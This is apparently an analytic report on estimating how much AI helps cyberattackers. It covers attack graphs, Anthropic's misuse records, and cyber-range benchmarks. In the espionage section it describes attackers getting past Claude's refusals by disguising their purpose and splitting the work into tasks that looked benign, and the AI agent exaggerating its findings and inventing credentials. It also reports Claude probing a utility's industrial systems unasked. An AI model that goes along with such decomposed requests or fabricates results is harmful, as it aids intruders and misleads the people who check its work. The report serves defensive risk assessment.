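|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes certain | 7.2% | 8.1% | 64.8% | 7.2% |
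| It becomes half as likely | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Making C certain raises the attacker's overall chance of success tenfold, while making A certain raises it by only a ninth. C is the bottleneck, so an AI system that helps with C is far more dangerous than one that gives equally good help with A. A test that averaged a model's scores across all four steps would not show this difference.

A defender, by contrast, can halve the chance of the whole attack by halving the chance of any one step, so the bottleneck is not necessarily the best step to protect. The choice depends on how hard each halving is. For A it means bringing the success rate down from 90% to 45%, and for C from 10% to 5%. Either could be easier. A might be a purchase that a shop can easily check, while C might be a skill that people practise in private, where nobody can interfere.

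### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

With only one route, every step is a chokepoint because the attacker can't avoid it. Suppose another step, E, can replace C and also has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of getting past this stage, which raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds to 12.3%.

C is still a bottleneck, since nine out of ten attackers fail at it, but it is no longer a chokepoint. If the defender blocks C completely, attackers can still use E, and their overall chance of success is 6.5%. Blocking D reduces that chance to zero, although D was one of the easiest steps. The effect of a partial defence now also depends on the step. Halving the chance of success at C leaves an overall chance of 9.4%, while halving it at D leaves 6.2%. To stop everyone at the difficult stage, the defender has to block both C and E, which together form a cut.

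A step is both a bottleneck and a chokepoint when it is hard and has no substitute. Help with such a step increases the danger most, and a defence that blocks it stops every modelled attack. Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis looks for the resource-intensive stages of cyberattacks. This can show where AI help would matter, but finding a chokepoint also requires searching for ways around each stage.

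Singhal and Ou show the difference on a small company network. An outsider who wants to control the company's database can reach it through either the web server or the employees' workstations. Of the network's three flaws, the one in the web server is the hardest to exploit, with a 20% chance of success. An attempt to exploit the database flaw has a 60% chance of success, so the route through the web server alone would succeed 12% of the time. Including the workstations raises the attacker's chance to 47%.

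Repairing the web server lowers this only to 43%, because attackers can still come through the workstations. Repairing the workstations, or changing the firewall so that they cannot connect to the database, lowers it to 12%. Repairing the database removes the known risk to it, but it may have to go offline for a while, which could cost the company revenue. Singhal and Ou conclude that different administrators could reasonably choose different options.

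A chatbot's refusal can be a chokepoint or one obstacle among several. Suppose C is getting technical advice from a well-guarded model and E is getting it from an open-weight model that no longer refuses. Even if the guarded model refuses every time, 6.5% of attackers still succeed. If E did not exist, the same refusals would stop them all. The guarded model's jailbreak rate would be zero in both cases, so its developer could not tell them apart from that rate alone.

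### Routes that nobody listed

An analyst can only assess the routes included in the tree. Schneier accepts that the analyst may always have forgotten an attack, so he recommends having other people add to the tree, over several months if necessary. Analysts can then reuse the finished tree for one product as a branch of many others.

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested how well the tool MulVAL predicts real attacks. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in all, and scanned them for known flaws. MulVAL used the scan results to predict which machines an outsider could fully control. Two teams, one of security researchers and one of specialists from the Swedish armed forces, then attacked the networks for two days with publicly available tools.

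| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible to take over | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had marked as impossible as one it had marked as possible. The low success rate on "possible" machines, six of 80, is weak evidence against the tool, because the teams might have taken more of them with more time. The 34 successes on "impossible" machines are much stronger evidence. In all 34 cases, the teams used a flaw that the scanner had missed. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven of the predictions, because MulVAL also modeled remote attacks as giving the intruder limited access, when these attacks gave full control. With both problems fixed, it predicted all 40 of the teams' successes.

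Sommestad and Sandström partly accept that the experiment tested the scanner rather than MulVAL, and they see little reason to doubt that attack graph tools give correct answers when their input is correct. But the tools' designers had recommended them because they could work automatically from such scans. The networks were also easier to map than most harm pathways, because their flaws were publicly known and a program could search for them, whereas no program can scan for all the ways to commit a fraud. AI agents may also find routes that an attack tree omits. In CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyberattacks that uses attack trees, models found routes that the designers had not planned.

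Analysts can prepare for some unknown routes by assuming that an undiscovered flaw exists and working out what an attacker could reach through it. Ou and colleagues built this kind of analysis into MulVAL. The analysis helps identify networks that a single new flaw would expose, but it does not estimate how likely such a flaw is. Six years later, Singhal and Ou still listed unknown flaws among the open problems.

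### Steps that succeed or fail together

The steps of an attack are often not independent, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at others. In an attack with two steps, for example, half of the attackers might be experts with a 90% chance at each step and the other half novices with a 10% chance at each. Then 81% of the experts and 1% of the novices succeed, which is 41% of all attackers. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives only 25%. A universal jailbreak could have a similar effect, since it might improve an attacker's chances at several steps.

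Routes can also share steps. If two routes begin with the same step, which has a 50% chance of succeeding, and every later step is certain to succeed, the true chance of success is 50%. Treating the routes as independent would give 75%.

Analysing each kind of attacker separately solves much of the first problem. Schneier recommends this because attackers differ in skill, money and willingness to take risks. An organised criminal may accept the risk of prison, while a bored graduate student probably won't. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook section on attack trees, bases its costs on an attacker who hires people for each task. A skilled hacker's costs could be quite different, and time might be a better measure than money. When routes share a step, the analyst can count it once before combining the routes. A more general solution is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the chance of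 each event depends on which earlier events have happened. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* treats Bayesian networks as one of the two main families of methods, alongside the descendants of threat trees.

### Attackers who adapt or try again

A real attacker can watch what happens and change plans, which a fixed probability for each step doesn't capture. Jha and colleagues therefore let the intruder choose the move in some states and leave the others to chance. They give the goal a value of 1 and work backwards. A state where the intruder chooses takes the value of the best available move, and a state where chance decides takes the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The value at the start is the intruder's chance of success with the best possible plan, which is the worst case for the defender.

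They used this to decide where to put an extra detector on a network with two target machines. The existing detector watched traffic from outside but not traffic between the machines, so the intruder's best plan was to take over the first machine and attack the second from there. This had a 20% chance of succeeding unnoticed. Adding a detector on the second machine reduced the chance to 16%, while adding one on the link between the machines reduced it to 2.5%. The probabilities were invented, but the example shows how a defender can plan for an intruder who looks for gaps in detection.

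Repeated attempts can matter even more, as they do in jailbreak tests. Ten independent tries at step C would raise the chance of completing it from 10% to 65%, and the chance of completing the original four-step attack from 6.5% to 42%. One solution is to define a step's probability as the chance that an attacker completes it, however many tries it takes. Wang and colleagues do this for graphs that contain loops, counting each attacker only once at each point. The estimate must then allow for how many tries an attacker can make. Ten attempts to persuade a chatbot may cost almost nothing, but ten failed purchases of a controlled material could use up the attacker's money and attract the police.

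### Graphs too large to use

The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of a network. MulVAL avoids listing them all by recording only which steps depend on which, and the number of those links grows roughly with the square of the network's size. The graph can therefore be computed, but it may still be hard to read. In the Swedish test, MulVAL's output for 199 machines contained almost 500,000 routes.

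Jha and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether a set of defences blocks every route. But finding the smallest such set is an NP-complete problem, so an exact search can take far too long on a large graph. They offer a shortcut that repeatedly removes the type of attack found in the most remaining combinations. The result may be larger than the smallest possible set, but they prove a limit on how much larger. *Analysis of Attack Graph Representations for Ranking Vulnerability Fixes* (Gonda, Pascal and colleagues, 2018) considers another shortcut, which ranks flaws by how central they are in the graph.

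Size is less of a problem for the pathways people draw for AI misuse, which may have only a few stages. A short pathway is easy to compute, but it may be short because the analyst has merged many different actions into one stage or left some out.

### Guessed probabilities

Many of the numbers in these graphs are guesses. Singhal and Ou converted official ratings of how complex each flaw was to exploit into probabilities: 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. For the chance that an employee would visit a malicious website, they relied on the judgement of the tool's user. Because the estimates are multiplied together, their errors compound. If each of four estimates is 50% too high, the final figure is about five times too high. Numerical risk models of AI misuse have the same problem, often with less data.

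Jha and colleagues let an analyst who has no data for a step leave out its probability and treat the step as the intruder's choice. This is cautious but may greatly exaggerate the danger. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool with built-in figures for how attacks and defences affect each other, so users need only describe their own systems. Users therefore share the same estimates, but any error in the figures affects all of them.

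Comparisons often hold even when errors in the probabilities make the overall estimate badly wrong. In the four-step attack, if the true chance of success at C were 20% instead of 10%, the overall chance would double to 13%. But C would still be the hardest step unless its true chance were at least 80%. Once E provides a way around C, no error in the probabilities could make C a chokepoint.

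## Records of real misuse

Records of real attacks can replace some of the guesswork in attack graphs. Accounts of past break-ins show which steps took attackers the most time and money, and AI companies' logs show which steps attackers now use models for. Those steps aren't necessarily ones where attackers need AI, because people also use it for work they could easily do themselves.

### From past attacks to a test of AI

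Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from a practical complaint. A high score on a hacking puzzle shows that a model has a skill, but it doesn't tell a company which of its defences to strengthen. They designed a framework to close that gap, with four stages of work:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks from records of real ones.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack.
3. Test the model on tasks that require the skills an attacker needs at those bottlenecks.
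4. Estimate how far the model would cut an attacker's costs at each stage of the attack.

They chose the attacks using Google's Threat Intelligence Group's records of more than 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks, along with the group's data on other cyber incidents. They settled on seven types that were both likely and damaging: phishing, malware (malicious software), floods of traffic that knock a service offline, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through software flaws still unknown to the maker.

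Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians price each year to measure inflation. The set could similarly show how much AI was helping attackers, provided that someone kept it up to date. The measure would be the change in the money, time, labour and specialist knowledge needed to carry out the same attacks, and in the difficulty of repeating them against many targets.

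They argue that the main danger is that AI will make it easy to complete a stage of an attack that used to be expensive, slow or too hard for less skilled attackers. This fits attack-graph calculations, in which help with the hardest step matters most.

### What each stage costs

Rodriguez and colleagues first listed possible bottlenecks, using detailed attack reconstructions by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. For phishing, these included gathering information about the target and getting the malicious message through. The researchers then surveyed ten of Google's own specialists in attacking computer systems to check which stages required the most resources.

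The survey covered 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The specialists estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each stage of an attack. They assumed the attacker was a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

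| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious program or other tool) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If AI made weaponisation free, an attack with these average costs would become about 36% cheaper, while free installation would save only 3%. A model's skill at weaponisation therefore deserves much more attention than its skill at installation. But even with free weaponisation, nearly two thirds of the cost would remain, so AI would have to help with several stages to eliminate most of it.

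The cost estimates are rough. One specialist made those for six of the 13 attacks, with comments from a second. Leaving out SolarWinds alone cuts the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The 10% threshold is also generous. With seven stages, an equal split would give each about 14% of the cost, so a stage can count as a bottleneck while costing less than average.

A bigger problem for judging misuse is that the survey measures the resources an expert needs for each stage, but different stages may stop a novice.

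### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the neglected stages

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a computer system, using up to 30 commands. The model solved 12 challenges according to the paper's introduction, but 11 according to its detailed results. The 11 were both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

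The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting software flaws. It often made small errors in commands, which ruined longer tasks, or kept trying minor variations of a plan that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough, though AI was already helping them work faster and on a larger scale. That conclusion is now out of date, since models released in 2026 get much further through simulated networks.

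The paper's criticism of other tests has held up better. Researchers had mostly tested whether models could find and exploit software flaws, and had paid little attention to whether models could help an attacker hide from defenders or keep access to a system (persistence). Rodriguez and colleagues also wanted more testing of reconnaissance, although earlier work had given it some attention.

This criticism is somewhat at odds with the cost survey. Rodriguez and colleagues say that hiding and persistence matter mainly during installation and command and control, which had the lowest costs of any stages in the survey. By their own argument, help with low-cost stages should matter least. Perhaps staying hidden is easy for a Google specialist but hard for a novice. Or perhaps attackers do much of this work earlier, when they write malware that security software won't recognise, so that the survey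 counted its cost under weaponisation. The survey can't show whether either explanation is right.

### A year of banned accounts

The Google DeepMind framework predicts where AI could help attackers, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has records of where they looked for help. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarized what the user had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

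| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to find their way around a network once inside. Preparing tools was the most expensive stage in Google's survey, so attackers seem to use AI for some of their most expensive work. Avoiding or weakening defences was the most common type of activity, found in 84.4% of accounts, which supports the complaint that researchers had tested it too little.

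Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The score adds its three parts, whereas conventional risk formulas multiply them. If someone had used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim, multiplying would give a risk of zero. Adding gives such a case a score above zero, which helps a company decide which accounts to investigate. The drawback is that the score does not estimate the chance that an attack will succeed, so the rise to 56% does not show that more attacks succeeded.

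Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also found changes in what attackers asked for. Searching for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers seem to have shifted some of their AI use from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the shift was modest. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

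The accounts with the highest scores tended to use AI for the later stages of an attack. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring itself. The score counts both the model's contribution and the damage, and an attacker already inside a network is likely to score highly on both.

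The number of techniques attackers used varied less with skill than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now perform late-stage work for people who once lacked the knowledge for it. This is plausible, but a count of techniques shows only what people asked for, not how well the techniques worked or what the same people could have done without AI.

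### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

One attacker in the study received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how this attacker, which the company considers a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

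| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the system |
| Studying the targets | Nearly all the work, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Nearly all the work | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Collecting login details and moving through networks | Nearly all the work | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
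| Collecting and sorting data | Worked with the least supervision of any attack phase | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | All the work | Used the records to resume the campaign or pass it on |

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

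The campaign relied mostly on freely available security tools, and the group was already well resourced. The AI therefore helped mainly by reducing the work at nearly every stage, rather than by solving a single problem that had held the group back. A test of only the hardest stage could have missed most of this benefit. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this looks more like throughput uplift than capability uplift, though Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

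The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. People had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If AI does most of the work but its results are unreliable, checking them may become a bottleneck.

Refusals did not prevent the campaign. The group misled Claude about its purpose and divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A test of openly harmful requests can easily miss this kind of misuse. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them.

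### Where the catalogue fits badly

Every observation in the study of banned accounts fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but version 18 of the catalogue had no entry for what made the espionage campaign unusual. The campaign used 30 techniques from 13 tactics, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute what set the campaign apart to the software that the group had built around Claude, which let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next with little human help.

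MITRE's own entry for the campaign has the same limitation. Almost all the techniques it lists are ordinary, such as scanning a network or logging in with a stolen account. One item records that the group obtained access to an AI system, but none covers an AI system carrying out the sequence of techniques. A defender who compared only lists of techniques could mistake this campaign for a much less automated one. The new techniques involving AI in MITRE's October update may fill part of this gap.

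Changes to the catalogue also make it harder to track trends. In April, MITRE split defence evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's study, into two tactics, one for stealth and one for damaging defences. Anyone who repeats the study with the current catalogue will have to reclassify the old observations before comparing them with the new ones.

### What the logs leave out

An AI company can see only how people use its own models, and attackers may use several companies' models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government organisations. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected, so each company's logs would have shown only part of the operation.

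The fuller account came from outside the AI companies. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from an attack on a water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that AI cut the time to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, using methods that were already public. Without being asked to, Claude also identified a system that could lead to the utility's industrial equipment. But its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

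AI greatly accelerated the earlier steps of this attack, but a login page still kept the attacker out of the industrial systems. An AI company's logs might show that an attacker tried such a step, but they often can't show whether it worked or what damage followed, so evidence from the victim's side matters.

Logs also leave out misuse that nobody detected. The 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned during the year, chosen because there was enough detail to classify them. Early bans may help explain why so few accounts used AI for the later stages. Suppose 100 attackers all intend to use AI at four successive stages, and the company bans half of those remaining after each stage. All 100 will appear in the records for the first stage, but only about 13 for the fourth. Attackers would appear to have little use for AI late in an attack because most were banned before they got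 that far.

Some attackers hide their identity by using other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no logs with an AI company.

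The September report also says that the methods used in the espionage campaign have spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. That is an important warning about what a person with few resources can now do, but the cases can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. None of the cyber cases involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the safeguards on those models, but the records would look the same if attackers had misused the models without being caught.

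Even complete logs would not measure uplift, because they have no comparison group. Without Claude, someone who used it to write malware might have written it almost as quickly with another model, or might not have managed it at all. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, larger or deeper each operation became with AI, but nobody observed the same attackers working without it.

### Bottlenecks that move

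Past attacks are a good guide to which tasks used to be difficult for attackers, but AI can quickly make those tasks easier. Google's cost survey covered attacks from 2010 to 2023 and assumed that the attacker had no AI. Finding previously unknown software flaws, an expensive task that kept less skilled attackers out, may already be getting easier.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. But Google had not yet seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. Three months later, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that targets a previously unknown flaw) that it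 believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this.

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included at least two undergraduates and used Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some may not have been real or usable, but work that once took experts months had become much easier to attempt.

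AI can also help attackers evade security software. Attackers have traditionally had to replace their tools once defenders learned to recognise them, which took time and money. Anthropic found that a suspected Russian espionage group had automated this work, using AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Defences that depend on recognising known malware may therefore take much less time and money to evade than past incidents suggest.

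As one stage of an attack becomes cheaper, the others make up more of the remaining cost. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the average cost in Google's survey to about 30% and become the largest expense. A test based on the old costs would still focus on weaponisation, even though further progress there could no longer help attackers much.

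Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their attacks, bottlenecks and tests for this reason. But incident records include misuse of a model only after it has happened and someone has noticed, so they can't show in advance what a newly released model would allow attackers to do.

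## Simulated attacks with many steps

Before a model is released, testers can look for new dangers by having it attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network. This is a chained-task test, in which an AI agent must complete several dependent steps in sequence to reach a goal, such as control of the network. The test covers much more of the pathway to harm than a hacking puzzle does, but only the part that happens on the network.

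### How a chained-task test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might have to find a password on one machine before it can log in to the next. The testers give the agent a goal and access to the network, then leave it to work alone.

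Testers can score full completion, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the final goal. They can also score partial progress by counting the steps it completes or noting the last milestone it reaches. According to The Decoder, The Last Ones has nine milestones, and the ninth is taking over the whole network.

Full completion is closer to what an attacker wants, but the completion rate stays at zero until some model finishes, so it can't show that models are getting close. Partial progress can show this, but an average can obscure large differences between runs. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of Mythos's ten runs reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps. Most of Mythos's lead over Opus came from the three complete runs.

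The number of steps an intruder completes is also only a rough guide to harm. An intruder may steal valuable data without ever taking over the network, or may complete 20 steps of preparation and steal nothing.

A model makes different choices each time it attempts a range, so testers repeat the run. They also limit how long each run may last, usually in tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos was still making progress as it approached the limit.

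The limit can greatly change the result. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped. The Decoder reports that older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, while the newest ones improved steeply beyond a million tokens. A test with a small budget would therefore have made the old and new models look more alike than they were.

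A failed run shows only that the model failed within its token budget, and an attacker with more money could let it continue. AISI found that raising the token limit also changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. In a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI estimated the length of the tasks that models could complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a token limit, models would have succeeded too often for a reliable estimate.

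### Why success on separate tasks can mislead

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and a failure at any step ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, its chance of finishing rises to about 72%. Testing each step separately would show a gain of four percentage points, but the agent would be almost four times as likely to complete the attack.

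Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They can often retry a failed step, which improves their chances. But they can also base later decisions on a mistake they haven't noticed. When tasks are separate, the agent usually gets a fresh start and a clear problem each time, so a mistake on one task can't ruin the next. On a range, the agent has to remember what it has learned about each machine, decide which opportunity to pursue and recognise when a plan won't work.

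*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately understates the risk. But this pattern suggests that it overstates the risk, since a model that passes every task but can't combine them is less dangerous than its task scores imply. Separate tests would understate the risk if an agent could get around the tasks it fails by taking another route. Testing the whole chain helps detect either error.

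AISI's results for the first version of Mythos are consistent with models doing better on single tasks than on chains of tasks. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, but finished The Last Ones range in 30% of its runs. The comparison is loose because the puzzles and the range differ in difficulty and in the skills they require.

### CyScenarioBench

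Irregular designed CyScenarioBench around attack trees. To build each tree, it studies a real cyber incident and picks out the attacker's decisions and the constraints on them. It then builds a new simulated network where an attacker would face similar decisions. Each node records the abilities that its step requires and the conditions the network must meet. Testers can therefore tell whether an agent failed because it lacked a skill, chose a bad branch or tried a step before meeting its preconditions.

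The benchmark has three levels:

| Level | What the agent must do | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use a single skill, such as writing a piece of code | Sequencing and adaptation |
| Path | Complete the steps along one branch of an attack tree | The rest of the operation |
| Campaign | Carry out a full attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Least of the three, but it is hard to design and loses value if models see it in training |

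A path mainly tests whether the agent can meet a series of conditions that are all required. A campaign also tests how it handles a choice of routes, including what it does when its preferred route fails. An agent that can follow one route when testers have narrowed the problem might waste its whole budget on the wrong route when it has to choose.

Irregular tries to make the networks realistic. Some have monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions, and simulated employees who differ in how easily a stranger can deceive them. The company builds every scenario from scratch and keeps it private, so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a published solution. But this also means outside researchers can't check how realistic the scenarios are or whether the scoring is fair.

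Irregular also admits that simulated networks can't fully reproduce the complexity, defenders and human behaviour of real ones. It says its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still crude and may miss gradual deterioration, and that the benchmark doesn't fully cover teams of agents or how a model's settings affect its performance.

Irregular also wants to measure how much a model would help a novice, by tracking how much the user needs to know and how much the model does alone. These are reasonable indications of uplift, but the published design includes no novices and no comparison group. A model that can run an attack by itself may remove the need for a skilled user, but a less autonomous model might help a novice a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the novice can follow its advice.

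The benchmark can still show large differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate on the scenarios of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of 22 single tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 (91%) at least once. The 91% and 59% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a task as solved after a single success and the second is an average success rate. Jailbreak success rates aren't directly comparable either when the tests allow different numbers of attempts.

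### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the scenario was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for scoring this before any model attempts the scenario. The method covers six abilities:

- finding software flaws
- writing programs that exploit them
- gathering information
- avoiding detection
- deceiving people
- planning and coordinating the operation

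The designers divide the scenario into steps and score each step from 0 to 10 on each of the first five abilities. They do this with written descriptions of what each score means, and a colleague reviews the result. If c₁ to c₅ are the scores for one step, the step's overall score is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The formula in effect turns each score c into an amount of difficulty, e^c − 1, adds the amounts and converts the total back into a score. At the higher scores, each extra point multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, so the hardest ability mostly determines the step's score. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploiting a flaw and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2 overall. If both scores were 3.0, the step would score 3.7.

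Irregular combines the steps in the same way, then adds one fifth of the planning score for the whole operation:

scenario score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. Planning can add at most two points.

Irregular applied the method to a ten-step imitation of attacks by a Russian espionage group. The two hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, in the "easy" range, which means a newcomer to security research could manage them. But the scenario as a whole scored 5.4, in the middle of the "medium" range, which means it requires an experienced researcher. Planning contributed about 0.8 points, and the combined steps contributed the rest. The scores for each step are more useful than the total for finding bottlenecks, because two scenarios can have the same total but be hard for different reasons.

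This way of combining steps resembles how an attack tree adds up costs at an AND node, where the attacker must complete every branch. The method treats a longer attack as more work. It does not directly measure the chance that one small error will ruin every later step, although the planning score may capture some of that risk.

Irregular accepts that the scale is subjective and that it measures difficulty for humans. Models have different strengths, so a step that is hard for a specialist could be easy for a model, or vice versa. SOLVE+ also leaves out anything physical, such as getting close to a building to reach its wireless network. It gives no separate score for writing malware, although about two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users had asked for help with this. Irregular's reason is that malware development is partly ordinary programming, which other tests cover.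 SOLVE+ scores the remaining parts, such as evading security software, under the other abilities.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before that equipment. The record of each step showed where the model got stuck, which a score for the whole range could not have done.

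AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones more often than the earlier one and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI took this as evidence that capability can jump without a new model release.

The table gives the number of successful runs on each range. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the true success rates that would fit the result.

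| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

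Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, and the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the later version completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete. Even three successes in ten are serious for a defender, though, because an attacker can run the model again.

AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, so it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and use a way into a well-designed network where nobody has deliberately left one. AISI spent five months on the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,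 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

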